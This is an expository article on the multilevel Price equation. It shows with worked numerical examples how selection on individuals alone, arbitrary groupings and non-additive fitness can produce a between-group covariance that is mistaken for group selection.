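# Cross-level by-products and false signs of group selection in the multilevel Price equation

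## The multilevel Price equation and how it came to be read as a measure of group selection

The Price equation is a formula in evolutionary theory for the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. It splits that change into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. A multilevel version, for populations that live in groups, splits the selection part into selection between groups and selection within them. Many biologists take the between-group part as a measure of group selection, meaning evolutionary change that happens because some groups do better than others. Critics dispute this reading because the between-group part can differ from zero even when no individual's fitness depends on its group.

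George Price had been a chemist, a science journalist and an engineer at IBM before he moved to the Galton Laboratories in London in 1967, aged 44, as Frank (1995) recounts in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*. *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) presented a first version of his treatment of selection, and a 1972 paper contained the multilevel form. Biologists were then arguing over altruism, behaviour that leaves an individual with fewer offspring and helps others to have more. For decades many of them had explained such behaviour as good for the species, without asking how it could survive competition from selfish individuals. By the 1960s there were two better explanations: altruism could spread because the help goes to relatives who carry the same genes (kin selection), or because groups with many altruists outgrow the rest (group selection).

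### Selection as covariance

Let z be the measured trait of an individual and w its fitness, the number of offspring it leaves. If taller individuals leave more offspring, average height should rise. Covariance puts a number on "taller individuals leave more offspring". For each individual, take the amount by which its trait exceeds the population average and the amount by which its fitness exceeds the average, and multiply the two. The covariance is the mean of these products:

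Cov(w, z) = mean[(w − mean(w)) · (z − mean(z))] = mean(wz) − mean(w)·mean(z)

It is positive when high values of z go with high values of w, negative when they go with low ones, and zero when there is no such tendency. The trait need not be a continuous quantity like height. In *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, Okasha (2004) explains that one can track the share of brown-eyed individuals by setting z = 1 for brown eyes and z = 0 for any other colour. The average of z is then that share.

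Variance measures how much a trait differs between individuals: it is the mean squared distance from the average, or the covariance of the trait with itself. Dividing Cov(w, z) by the variance of z gives the regression slope of fitness on the trait. This is the slope of the straight line that best fits a plot of w against z, and it tells how much fitness changes, on average, for each extra unit of trait. So

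Cov(w, z) = slope of w on z × Var(z)

Selection needs variation in a trait and an association between that variation and fitness. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, points out that the product of slope and variance gives the effect of selection correctly however badly the straight line fits the points. The Price equation therefore doesn't assume a straight-line relation between trait and fitness, although the line has misled some people into thinking it does.

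A covariance is a statistical association and need not reflect a cause. Height might covary with fitness only because tall individuals happen to be resistant to some disease. Okasha treats a positive covariance as evidence, which further facts can overturn, that the trait affects fitness.

### The equation

The covariance form was not Price's alone. Alan Robertson in 1966 and C. C. Li in 1967 had reached it independently. What Price added was a second term that makes the equation exact in every case. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Let q be the share of the parent population that a given parent makes up, and q′ the share of the offspring population that descends from that parent. Fitness links the two: q′ = q·w/mean(w). Let Δz be the difference between the average trait of a parent's offspring and the parent's own trait. Then

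Δmean(z) = Σ q′(z + Δz) − Σ qz = Σ (q′ − q)z + Σ q′Δz

In the first sum only the shares change, while in the second only the trait values do. Substituting for q′ and multiplying through by mean(w) turns the first sum into a covariance and the second into an average, which the letter E (for expectation) marks:

mean(w)·Δmean(z) = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The first term is selection. The second covers anything that makes offspring differ systematically from their parents, such as biased mutation or a change in the food supply. From here on, we set it to zero by assuming that offspring have, on average, the trait values of their parents. Michael Wade, an evolutionary biologist, warned in 1985 that where transmission and reproduction also alter the trait, the covariance describes selection but not the response to it. The assumption excludes such cases, but little is lost here because the question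 about group selection concerns the covariance. Many authors also divide every fitness by the population average, which makes mean(w) equal to 1 and Cov(w, z) equal to the change in the mean trait value.

### Splitting the covariance by group

Suppose the individuals are divided into groups of equal size, and let Z and W be the averages of z and w within a group. The derivation takes three steps.

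Inside any one group, the definition of covariance gives

mean of wz in the group = Cov(w, z) in the group + W·Z

Averaging both sides over all the groups gives the mean of wz over the whole population, since the groups are equally large:

mean(wz) = E[Cov(w, z) within groups] + mean(WZ)

Finally, subtract mean(w)·mean(z) from both sides. The left side becomes Cov(w, z). On the right, mean(w) is also the average of W over the groups, and mean(z) the average of Z, so what remains of the last term is the covariance of W and Z:

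Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z) within groups]

The between-group term, Cov(W, Z), measures how far groups with a higher average trait value also have higher average fitness. The within-group term measures how far individuals with a higher trait value than their groupmates also have more offspring than them, averaged over the groups. If groups differ in size, each must be weighted by its number of members.

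An invented population of eight individuals in two groups illustrates the two terms. Altruists have z = 1 and the rest have z = 0.

| Group | Altruists | Offspring of each altruist | Others | Offspring of each other | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 0.75 | 6.25 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 2.75 |

In both groups, an altruist leaves one fewer offspring than a non-altruist, so the share of altruists falls within each group and the within-group term is −0.1875. But the group with more altruists produces far more offspring, and the between-group term is +0.4375. The two terms sum to +0.25. Dividing by the average fitness of 4.5 gives a rise of about 0.056 in the overall share of altruists. A direct count gives the same result, since altruists are 4 of the 8 parents and produce 20 of the 36 offspring.

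The same numbers illustrate partial regression slopes. The plain slope of fitness on the individual trait is +1, since altruists average 5 offspring and the others 4. That comparison mixes the cost of altruism with the advantage of living in group A, where most of the altruists are. A partial slope separates the two by measuring how fitness changes with one variable while the other stays fixed. With the group mean trait Z fixed, the slope of fitness on z is −1, the cost. With z fixed, the slope of fitness on Z is +8, because altruists and non-altruists alike have 4 more offspring in A than in B, where Z is 0.5 lower. This is a group effect, a difference that group membership makes to the fitness of an individual whose own traits stay the same. The between-group term instead uses the plain slope of W on Z, which is 7, and multiplies it by the variance of Z, 0.0625. The plain slope is lower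 than the partial one because group A has more altruists, who bear the cost.

Price himself worked from the top down, as Lehtonen notes in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*. When the equation is written with whole groups as the units, its second term, E(wΔz), contains the change in each group's average trait. That change results from selection among the group's members, so the equation can be applied to it again. The same step can be repeated for more than two levels, because groups can contain subgroups and individuals contain genes.

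### The standard reading

Okasha lists Price (1972), W. D. Hamilton (1975) and Wade (1985) among those who took the between-group term to be the effect of group selection and the within-group term to be the effect of individual selection. Hamilton, a founder of kin selection theory, had been as dismissive of group selection in the 1960s as most of his colleagues. ProSocial World (2022) quotes his recollection of telephoning Price, some months before Price's death, to say that a group-level extension of the formula had given him a far better understanding of group selection.

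In his 1975 paper, Hamilton applied the multilevel Price equation to a model of J. B. S. Haldane's. Khan explains the argument in *Innate social aptitudes of man*, an article with the same title as Hamilton's paper. In the model, each altruist gives up k units of fitness and adds K units in total to the other n − 1 members of its group. Each altruist therefore adds K − k to its group's total fitness. If W is the mean fitness of a subpopulation and Z is the frequency of a gene for altruism there, the slope of W on Z is K − k. Within a group, an altruist is less fit than a non-altruist by k + K/(n − 1). The first term is the fitness it gives up, and the second is the share of its help that every other member receives but it does not.

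Suppose first that groups form at random from a population in which a share p are altruists. Of the total variance p(1 − p), a fraction 1/n then lies between groups and (n − 1)/n within them. Multiplying each slope by its variance and adding the two terms, everything with K in it cancels:

mean(w)·Δp = −k·p(1 − p)

So altruism declines, however great the benefit K, even though the between-group term is positive whenever K exceeds k. Hamilton then let like associate with like, so that the genes of two members of the same group had a correlation F. This moves variance from within groups to between them, and altruism spreads if K/k > 1/F. If F is one half, for example, the help has to be worth more than twice its cost. Separating the two terms made it possible to check claims about the good of the group by calculation.

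Okasha gives a more general reason for the reading's appeal, which is that each term is zero when the process it supposedly measures is absent. If all groups are equally fit, there can hardly be group selection, and Cov(W, Z) is zero. If all members within each group are equally fit, there is seemingly no selection between individuals, and the within-group term is zero. Okasha adds in a note that a zero within-group term does not by itself show that selection between individuals is absent, because the term is also zero if selection favours the trait in some groups and opposes it equally in others.

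Researchers still read the between-group covariance as a measure of group selection. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (Gardner, 2015) uses it as the formal definition of group selection. Gardner prefers to call the other term "within-group selection" rather than "individual selection", because the undivided Cov(w, z) also describes selection with individuals as its units and could equally be called individual selection. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), a simulation study of how groups come to manage shared resources, labels the two terms "group selection" and "individual selection" in the equation itself.

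### Two meanings of group fitness

Here, a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members. It could also be defined as the number of daughter groups the group founds, and the two definitions can rank groups differently. Suppose one group of ten leaves forty offspring, who stay together in two large groups, and another group of ten leaves thirty, who disperse into six small ones. The first group has the higher average member fitness (4 versus 3), but the second founds more daughter groups (6 versus 2).

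Biologists call the corresponding analyses multilevel selection 1 and 2, or MLS1 and MLS2. MLS1 follows the frequencies of different types of individual in a population that has groups, and MLS2 follows the frequencies of different types of group. Gardner has argued that a fully genetical theory removes the distinction, but the derivation above depends on it, because its first and third steps require W to be the average of w over the group. The number of daughter groups need not have a fixed relation to the members' offspring numbers. Group fitness therefore means average member fitness below, unless stated otherwise.

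### An identity, for any data and any grouping

The derivation used the definition of covariance and the fact that every individual belongs to exactly one group. It assumed nothing about biology, so the result is an identity that holds for any table of traits and fitnesses. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies the same expansion to both learning and natural selection, and in learning, too, it follows from the notation alone.

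Critics have held this against the equation. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's advice that to win you must score more goals than the other side, which is true but unhelpful. Gardner replies that a child who does not yet know the aim of the game needs exactly this advice, and that the equation likewise defines selection and was never meant to predict its course. Both sides agree that the equation is true by definition. If the split holds for any data, the fact that it holds for a particular population can't be evidence that group selection took place there.

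The equation also holds for any grouping. Okasha remarks that the formalism would work just as well if the investigator drew the groups arbitrarily and they had no biological reality. For example, the eight individuals in the table can be sorted on paper into two new groups of four, keeping their recorded offspring numbers. If all the altruists go into one group and the others into the second, the between-group term is +0.25 and the within-group term is zero. If each group has two altruists, the between-group term is zero and the within-group term is +0.25. The total is +0.25 under every grouping, but the supposed amount of group selection changes from 0.4375 in the original groups to 0.25 or 0 in the new ones, even though nothing has happened to the individuals.

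Lehtonen considers a population that has no groups. An investigator can still assign its members to arbitrary groups and calculate both terms, and the between-group term may well be nonzero. Lehtonen therefore writes only that the two terms are "commonly thought to" correspond to selection between and within groups. Requiring that the groups be real, such as colonies or herds, rules out arbitrary groupings, but it does not settle what a nonzero Cov(W, Z) means when real groups make no difference to anyone's fitness.

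## How selection on individuals alone produces a between-group term

Suppose that an individual's fitness depends on its own trait and on nothing else, and that the relation is a straight line:

w = a + bz

Here a is the fitness of an individual with trait value zero, and b is the number of extra offspring per unit of trait. Individuals don't help or harm each other, so an individual would leave the same number of offspring in any group. The between-group term is usually not zero, even though there is no group effect.

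Averaging both sides over the members of a group gives W = a + bZ. The constant a doesn't covary with anything, so

Cov(W, Z) = Cov(a + bZ, Z) = b·Var(Z)

In the same way, the within-group term is b times the average variance of z inside groups, and the total, Cov(w, z), is b·Var(z). As long as b is not zero, the between-group term's share of the total is therefore

Cov(W, Z) / Cov(w, z) = Var(Z) / Var(z)

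Neither a nor b appears on the right-hand side, so the share does not depend on how strong selection is or whether it favours high or low values of the trait. It depends only on how individuals with different trait values are distributed among the groups, and an investigator could calculate it before any of them reproduced.

### Four moths

Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, imagines moths whose darker wings hide them better from predators, so that a moth's score for wing shade equals its number of offspring (w = z). He also gives a population of four, which we can treat as moths too, with trait values {1, 2} in one group and {2, 3} in the other. Their mean fitness is 2 and Cov(w, z) is 0.5, so the mean trait value rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25. A direct count confirms this, since the eight offspring's trait values add up to 18, an average of 2.25 compared with the parents'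 2.

The group means are 1.5 and 2.5, and their variance is 0.25. Dividing this variance by the mean fitness gives a between-group contribution of 0.125. The variance within each group is also 0.25, so the within-group contribution is also 0.125. On the standard reading, half the change is due to group selection.

Now put the same four moths into different groups:

| Groups | Group means Z | Between-group part of Δmean(z) | Within-group part of Δmean(z) |
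|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {2, 3} | 1.5 and 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 2} | 2 and 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

Each moth has the same wings and number of offspring as before, but the supposed group selection is gone. This happens because the within-group term compares individuals only with their groupmates. The darkest moth leaves three times as many offspring as the lightest. If the two are in the same group, the within-group term includes this difference. Otherwise, the difference can enter the total only through the between-group term, even though it does not depend on their groups.

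The by-product remains when groups matter. In the altruism example of the previous section, the offspring numbers all fit w = 1 − z + 8Z, so W = 1 + 7Z. The between-group term, 7 × 0.0625 = 0.4375, is the sum of a group effect of +0.5 and a by-product of −0.0625, which comes from the cost of altruism. The between-group term therefore underestimates the group effect.

That example also has terms of opposite sign, which straight-line selection on individuals cannot produce by itself, since b·Var(Z) and b times the within-group variance always have the sign of b. A by-product is therefore easiest to mistake for group selection when both levels seem to favour the same trait. (Curved fitness functions, the subject of the next section, can give opposite signs without any group effect.)

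### From none of the total to all of it

If groups of n individuals form at random from a large population, each group mean is an average of n independent draws, so its variance is Var(z)/n. The expected between-group share is therefore 1/n of the total, which is half for pairs, 10 per cent for groups of ten and 1 per cent for groups of a hundred.

In a small population the expected share is a little lower than 1/n. For N individuals it is (N − n)/(n(N − 1)), which approaches 1/n as N grows. The four moths can be split into pairs in three ways. Two of these produce the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, since either moth with the value 2 can join the lightest one, and give a share of one half. The third produces {1, 3} and {2, 2} and gives a share of zero. The average is one third, which matches the formula.

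Groups in nature seldom form at random. Let r be the correlation between the trait values of two members of the same group. Then

Var(Z) / Var(z) = r + (1 − r)/n

In large groups the between-group share is close to r, the correlation between groupmates. If r is one half, the share in groups of a hundred is 50.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if groupmates are uncorrelated. Groupmates can be correlated because relatives live together or because animals settle near others like themselves. This correlation allowed altruism to spread in Hamilton's model, but it raises the between-group share even if groupmates do nothing for one another. A large between-group term is therefore weak evidence of a group effect in a species that lives in family groups.

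When all the members of each group are identical, the between-group term accounts for all of the change due to selection. The philosopher Sober (1980) described six such populations in *Holism, Individualism, and the Units of Selection*. Everyone in the first is one foot tall, everyone in the second two feet, and so on up to six, and natural selection favours taller individuals. Suppose that the populations are equally large and that each individual's number of offspring equals its height in feet. Mean height then rises from 3.5 feet to about 4.33, all of it due to the between-group term. Sober doubted that many biologists would call this group selection. Bourrat considers it absurd to conclude that all the selection is at the group level, since only an individual's own height affects its fitness. His verdict rests partly on the assumption that a genuine biological collective requires at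 least some interaction between its members.

Groups much like Sober's exist. In *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Shelton and Michod (2020) discuss *Basichlamys* and *Tetrabaena*, volvocine algae that form small colonies. Each colony has only a few cells and develops from a single cell, so Shelton and Michod treat its cells as identical. The within-group term is then zero, and all of the selective change falls into the between-group term, whether or not living in a colony affects a cell's survival or reproduction.

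### Deer, tall groups and a name

The idea is older than the Price equation. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the biologist George C. Williams contrasted a "herd of fleet deer" with a "fleet herd of deer". Suppose that fast deer escape predators more often than slow ones. A herd with many fast deer will then lose fewer members, and its average speed will go with high average fitness. But the deer are fast because speed helped individual deer to escape. The herd's success is only the sum of theirs. (It would be another matter if predators chose which herd to attack by its average speed, as lions do in an example of Sober's about zebras.)

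Williams called such an advantage a fortuitous group benefit. *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis* (Okasha and Paternotte, 2012) defines a group adaptation as a feature that evolved because it benefits the group, and a fortuitous group benefit as one that benefits the group but evolved for another reason. Williams made the same distinction outside the debate about groups, using the example of earthworms, which improve the soil with guts that evolved to feed the worms themselves.

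Williams asked why a trait had evolved, and he had no covariance to interpret. His distinction between a herd of fleet deer and a fleet herd of deer still applies to the between-group term, because a herd of fleet deer has both a high mean trait value (Z) and a high mean fitness (W).

Sober named Williams's reasoning the "artefact argument". Differences in success between groups are not enough for group selection, since they may be an artefact of differences between individuals, so one has to ask what caused them. In the 1980 paper, a group reproduces by founding new colonies, so group fitness is defined differently than in the between-group term, which uses the average fitness of members. The argument applies to either definition of group fitness, provided that a group succeeds only because its members do.

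To exclude artefacts, Sober also considered counting a change as group selection only if it would not have happened had all the individuals formed a single interbreeding population. This test correctly excludes the height case, because the taller individuals would do just as well after a merger. But he rejected the test as too generous, because almost every organism's fitness depends on the others around it. In a 1954 experiment with fruit flies, Levene, Pavlovsky and Dobzhansky found that one chromosome type, Arrowhead, was fitter than another, Chiricahua, when only those two competed, but less fit than Chiricahua when a third type was present. Sober did not think that keeping such competitors in separate cages would amount to group selection. So even if there is a group effect, and the between-group term is more than a by-product, whether to call the change group selection remains a separate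 question.

Sober returned to the height example in 1984 and, according to Okasha, concluded from it that variance between groups in average individual fitness is not sufficient for group selection. Sober was not writing about the Price equation, but the example is also a direct problem for anyone who reads Cov(W, Z) as group selection.

Leonard Nunney (1985) raised the problem for the covariance method, as did Heisler and Damuth's *A method for analyzing selection in hierarchically structured populations* (1987). According to Okasha, Heisler and Damuth observed that most biologists would see no group selection where fitness depends only on an individual's own trait, since one can then predict evolution without considering the groups. For example, anyone who knows the four moths' trait values and offspring numbers can work out the rise of 0.25 without knowing who lives with whom. As a remedy,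 Heisler and Damuth proposed contextual analysis, a regression that includes both z and Z.

Part of the disagreement is over what individual-level selection is. Bourrat (2016) notes in *Generalizing Contextual Analysis* that for Heisler and Damuth it consists of fitness differences between individuals within a group, while for Nunney it consists of fitness differences between individuals across the whole population. In the straight-line case, Nunney's version gives the full b·Var(z), leaving nothing for the groups. The by-product is the part of this total that the within-group term leaves out.

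Okasha's 2004 paper described the association between Z and fitness as a possible side effect. According to Bourrat, the current name, "cross-level by-product", comes from Okasha's 2006 book *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*. The term also covers by-products that run downwards, from the group level to the individual level. In the altruism example, altruists leave more offspring on average than non-altruists only because most of them live in the more productive group.

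### Pseudo-groups

Groups that make no difference to anyone's fitness may not count as groups at all. Shelton and Michod use the term "pseudo-groups" for arbitrary groups that an investigator marks out in a population, such as "herds" made by drawing lines on a map of grazing deer. They take the term from Peter Godfrey-Smith and Benjamin Kerr.

Pseudo-groups can also be real, physically cohesive objects, so cohesion does not rule out a by-product. In one version of Shelton and Michod's model of the algae, cells stay together for a time after dividing, and this has no effect on how well they survive or grow. The colonies would be visible under a microscope, but they are still pseudo-groups because each cell has the fitness it would have had alone.

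Sober and David Sloan Wilson (1998) avoided the problem by defining an individual's group as those others whose trait affects its fitness. Okasha points out that groups then differ from trait to trait, so an animal may belong to one group for body size and another for parental care. If no individual's trait affects another's fitness, there are no groups with respect to that trait, and so no group selection. The between-group term can keep its usual interpretation, because the definition rules out calculating it for pseudo-groups.

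Sober and Wilson's definition of a group gives the right answer when there is no group effect, but the measured group selection jumps as soon as there is a tiny one, as Shelton and Michod explain. Take groups of identical members and let w = z + cZ, where c is the strength of the group effect. If c is zero, there are no groups in Sober and Wilson's sense, so group selection is zero. If c is 0.001, there are groups, and because their members don't vary, the between-group term is the entire change, although only about a thousandth of it comes from the group effect. Okasha considers this jump a problem, and the example supports him. The definition determines whether one may calculate the between-group term, but it does not remove the by-product of individual selection from that term.

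### Correlated traits and correlated levels

A similar difficulty arises without groups. Suppose that in some species coloration affects fitness and weight does not, but darker animals tend to be heavier. Weight will then covary with fitness. Biologists and philosophers say there is selection *of* the heavier animals but selection *for* dark coloration, since only coloration causes the difference in fitness. Shelton and Michod, who give this example, remark that such spurious correlations seldom cause much conceptual trouble at a single level. Okasha treats the cross-level by-product as a special case of this, in which z affects fitness, Z is correlated with z, and so Z covaries with fitness too.

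However, z and Z are more tightly linked than coloration and weight, which are correlated in this species but might not be in another. Because Z is an average of z values, the two must be correlated unless every group has the same mean. Their covariance is always Var(Z), so their squared correlation is Var(Z)/Var(z). In the straight-line case, this ratio is the by-product's share of the total. The more closely an individual's trait resembles its group's average, the more of the selection on individuals appears between groups.

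Dyeing an animal changes its coloration but not its weight, whereas changing one moth's trait also changes its group's mean trait. Bourrat changes the trait of one moth in the group {2, 3} from 2 to 1 while keeping its number of offspring at 2. Within that group, the slope of fitness on the trait falls from 1 to 0.5. The group's mean trait also drops, from 2.5 to 2, so the slope of W on Z rises from 1 to 2, even though Bourrat intervened on only one member. Changing two members in opposite directions can keep Z fixed, but, as Bourrat says, this is a special case, and Z cannot change unless some z changes.

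An individual's Z can still change while its z stays the same, if it moves to another group or its groupmates change. Comparing individuals with similar z in groups with different Z can therefore distinguish an effect of Z from an effect of z. Sober's six populations don't allow this comparison, because everyone of a given height lives in the same group.

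## What changes when individual fitness is not additive

The formula W = a + bZ depends on every extra unit of the trait adding the same number of offspring. Such effects are called additive, meaning that an individual's fitness is a constant plus a fixed contribution from each unit of each trait. Few traits can have additive effects over their whole range. Being a little larger may help an animal, for example, but further increases in size eventually stop helping. When effects are not additive, two groups with the same mean trait value can differ in mean fitness, and selection on individuals alone can produce between-group and within-group terms of opposite sign.

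### Curves and combinations

In non-additive individual selection, fitness depends only on an individual's own traits, but it is not a linear sum of them. This can happen when fitness is a curved function of a single trait. The curve may flatten out (diminishing returns), as when an animal's tenth meal does less for it than the first. It may also steepen (accelerating returns), or rise to an optimum and then fall, as when the smallest animals freeze and the largest starve. Heterozygote advantage also produces an optimum, because individuals with one copy of a gene are fitter than those with two or none. Van Veelen notes in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* that a quadratic function can describe such cases.

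Fitness can also be non-additive because the effect of one trait depends on another trait of the same individual. Suppose that a dark-winged moth that rests on dark bark leaves three offspring, and every other moth leaves one. Each trait increases fitness only when the moth also has the other, so no fixed contributions from the two traits can add up to these numbers.

Statisticians call this an interaction between traits, which is easily confused with interaction between individuals. The causal diagrams in *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* (2021) distinguish the two. In non-social evolution, the only arrow into an individual's fitness comes from its own phenotype. In social evolution, another arrow comes from the phenotypes of its social partners. Whether these effects are linear is a separate question. The altruism example, w = 1 − z + 8Z, is social and additive, while w = z² is non-social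 and non-additive.

### Why the mean trait value is no longer enough

If w = z², two groups with trait values {2, 2} and {1, 3} have the same mean trait value, 2, but different mean fitness. Members of the first group leave 4 offspring each, while those of the second leave 1 and 9, an average of 5. The second group is fitter even though no member helps another. Fitness rises more steeply at higher trait values, so the member with trait value 3 leaves 5 more offspring than an individual with trait value 2, while the member with trait value 1 leaves only 3 fewer.

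The same holds for any quadratic fitness function. Let

w = bz + cz²

and average over the members of a group:

W = bZ + c · mean(z²)

The variance of z inside the group, V, is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so mean(z²) = Z² + V. Therefore

W = bZ + c(Z² + V)

If c is positive, spread within a group raises its fitness, and if c is negative, spread lowers it. (A constant a, as in the straight-line case, would raise all groups equally.) Taking the covariance of both sides with Z gives the between-group term:

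Cov(W, Z) = b·Var(Z) + c·Cov(Z², Z) + c·Cov(V, Z)

The first part is the familiar by-product of linear selection. The other two come from the curvature of the fitness function, and the last depends on whether groups with a higher mean trait value also vary more internally. The between-group share of the total therefore now depends on b and c as well as on how trait values are distributed among groups, and it can be negative.

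Fitness that depends on a combination of traits has a similar effect. The average of a product xy over a group is XY, the product of the group means, plus the covariance of x and y inside the group, so group fitness depends on how the traits are combined in individuals. Suppose one pair of moths has a dark moth with the resting habit and a pale moth without it, and another pair has a dark moth without the habit and a pale moth with it. In both pairs, half the moths are dark and half have the habit, but mean fitness is 2 in the first pair and 1 in the second.

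An investigator who recorded only wing shade would find that a dark moth leaves three offspring in one group and one in the other, and could mistake this difference for a group effect. It arises because the two dark moths also differ in an individual trait, where they rest. An unmeasured trait could create the same false appearance even if its effect were additive. Mayo and Gilinsky (1987), in *Models of Group Selection*, credit Sober with the general warning that a dependence of fitness on group context may be only a correlation, which leaves its cause open.

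### Opposite signs from an optimum

Suppose that fitness is highest at a trait value of 3 and falls off on both sides:

w = 10 − (z − 3)²

Four individuals live in two groups:

| Group | Trait values | Offspring | Z | W | Cov(w, z) in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 6, 9 | 1.5 | 7.5 | +0.75 |
| B | 3, 5 | 10, 6 | 4 | 8 | −2 |

Group B has the higher mean trait value and the higher mean fitness, so the between-group term is positive, at 1.25 × 0.25 = +0.3125. The within-group term is the average of +0.75 and −2, which is −0.625. The total is −0.3125, and dividing it by the mean fitness of 7.75 gives a change of about −0.04 in the mean trait value.

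On the standard reading, group selection favours the trait and individual selection opposes it more strongly. The altruism example had the same signs, which are typical of a costly trait that helps the group. For example, the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* secretes siderophores, molecules that scavenge iron. According to *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution*, a cell that makes them has fewer resources left for reproduction, but the whole microcolony shares the iron. In the optimum example, however, each of the four individuals would leave the same number of offspring whether it lived alone or with any other companions.

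The signs differ because the groups occupy different parts of the curve. Both members of A are below the optimum, so the slope of fitness on the trait is +3. In B, one member is at the optimum and the other is above it, so the slope is −2. Although B's slope is shallower, B counts for more in the within-group term because its variance is four times as large. B also has slightly higher mean fitness than A, because its mean trait value is closer to the optimum, which raises its fitness by more than its greater spread lowers it.

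A simulation of van Veelen's illustrates how the slope depends on which part of a curve the individuals occupy. It had 2,500 parents at each of eleven trait values from 0 to 1, with an expected 1 + z² offspring each. A straight line fitted to the results had a slope of 0.984, although the true function has no linear term at all. If the trait values had run only from 0 to 0.5, the expected slope would have been 0.5. The Price equation is exact in both cases, but van Veelen takes such a dependence on the make-up of the parent population as a symptom that the fitted model is wrong. Groups with different ranges of trait values are like different parent populations, so the slope within each can differ from the slope between them. (A regression on both z and Z also goes wrong in the optimum example, as a later section explains.)

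Regrouping the same four individuals, with the same offspring numbers, changes even the signs:

| Groups | Between-group term | Within-group term |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 5} | +0.3125 | −0.625 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 5} | −0.1875 | −0.125 |
| {1, 5} and {2, 3} | −0.4375 | +0.125 |

In the second grouping, selection at both levels appears to oppose the trait, and in the third, individual selection appears to favour it at the group's expense. Averaged over random groupings, the between-group term is still one third of the total, as it was for the four moths, because this result doesn't depend on the shape of the fitness function. But in a single grouping, its share can now be as low as −1 or as high as +1.4.

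The misleading pattern can arise without an optimum, even when the trait lowers individual fitness in every group, as altruism should. The fact that the trait lowers fitness only in group B is therefore not a reliable clue for telling such cases from altruism. Let w = (4 − z)² for trait values between 0 and 4, so that more of the trait always means fewer offspring. A group with trait values {0, 4} then has 16 and 0 offspring, and a group with {1, 2} has 9 and 4. The trait lowers fitness within both groups, and the within-group term is −8.625. Yet the first group has the higher mean trait value (2 versus 1.5) and the higher mean fitness (8 versus 6.5), so the between-group term is +0.1875. The first group's mean fitness is higher because its trait values are more spread out, and the member with trait value 0 leaves enough offspring to make up for the one that leaves none.

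### Additivity as a test for group selection

In the 1980s, some philosophers of biology proposed using additivity to distinguish group selection from effects that only look like it. Mayo and Gilinsky quote William Wimsatt's concern that if additive effects at a lower level fully account for a component of fitness at a higher level, the apparent higher-level force is only a "summative redescription" of the lower-level forces. The herd of fleet deer would be an example. In *Units of Selection and the Structure of the Multi-Level Genome*, Wimsatt (1981) therefore looked for heritable variance in fitness that is independent of context at one level but not at any lower level.

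Lloyd (1986), in *Evaluation of Evidence in Group Selection Debates*, restated this in terms of additive variance, the part of the variance in fitness that a linear sum of contributions can account for. The concept goes back to R. A. Fisher, whose 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection" states that the rate of evolution is proportional to the additive variance in fitness, as Godfrey-Smith (1992) explains in *Additivity and the Units of Selection*. Under Lloyd's test, which she called the additivity criterion, a type of entity is a unit of selection if there is additive variance in some component of fitness among entities at its level that does not appear as additive variance at any lower level.

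Lloyd illustrates non-additive individual fitness with groups of mixed height. If individuals do well because their *group* is tall, a short individual fares differently in a tall group than in a short one. Individual height then makes no fixed contribution to fitness, so the variance in fitness among individuals is not additive, while the variance among groups may well be additive in average height.

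Okasha's simpler summary of the criterion is that selection acts only at a lower level if the types of individual that groups contain explain all the variance in group fitness additively. Non-additive variance in group fitness would then be the sign of group selection. This implies two claims, which Okasha assesses separately: that group selection always makes some of the variance in group fitness non-additive, and that without group selection all of it is additive.

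Group selection does not always bring non-additive variance. Sober and Wilson showed this in *A Critical Review of Philosophical Work on the Units of Selection Problem* (1994) with a model of altruists and selfish individuals, which Okasha describes. Selfish individuals are fitter within each group, but groups with more altruists are fitter, and group fitness can be a linear function of the proportion of altruists. That proportion then explains all the variance in group fitness additively, even though each individual's fitness depends on its groupmates. The earlier altruism example is such a case, since W = 1 + 7Z is linear.

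Okasha defends the other claim, that without group selection all the variance in group fitness is additive. The claim is false if group selection means a nonzero between-group term. Suppose mean fitness is 2 in a group with no altruists, 4 in a group where half are altruists, and 2 in a group where all are. The between-group term, Cov(W, Z), is then zero, but the variance in group fitness is not additive. Okasha prefers to say that group selection requires a group effect, and he gives a short proof of the claim under that definition.

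Suppose there are two types, A and S, with fitnesses w_A and w_S. If there are no group effects, these fitnesses are the same in every group. Replacing one S with an A then changes the group's total number of offspring by w_A − w_S, however many A's the group already has. Group fitness is therefore a linear function of the proportion of A's, and all its variance is additive.

This result would be useful if it held in general, because non-additive group fitness would then prove that there was a group effect. Additive group fitness still could not rule out group selection, because of Sober and Wilson's case. Okasha calls the result limited and doesn't think it fully rescues the criterion. It is more limited than he suggests, because with w = z² the groups {2, 2} and {1, 3} have fitness that is not additive in the trait, even though there is no group effect.

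### Why two types are a special case

The proof depends on the assumption of two types, because a straight line can pass through any two points. If z can only be 0 or 1, then z² equals z, so bz + cz² is just (b + c)z. Group fitness is also linear in Z, because the variance inside a group of zeros and ones is V = Z(1 − Z), which makes Z² + V equal to Z. The variance therefore has no separate effect on group fitness.

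With a third trait value, this works only if the three fitnesses lie on a straight line when plotted against the trait. The groups {2, 2} and {1, 3} have the same mean, Z = 2, but fitnesses of 4 and 5, so group fitness is not a function of Z. Such traits are not unusual. Okasha notes that z can be the frequency of an allele in a diploid individual, which is 0, ½ or 1. Suppose that individuals with one copy of the allele leave three offspring and the others leave two. A pair with one copy each has a mean fitness of 3, and a pair in which one has two copies and the other has none has a mean fitness of 2, although the allele frequency is ½ in both pairs.

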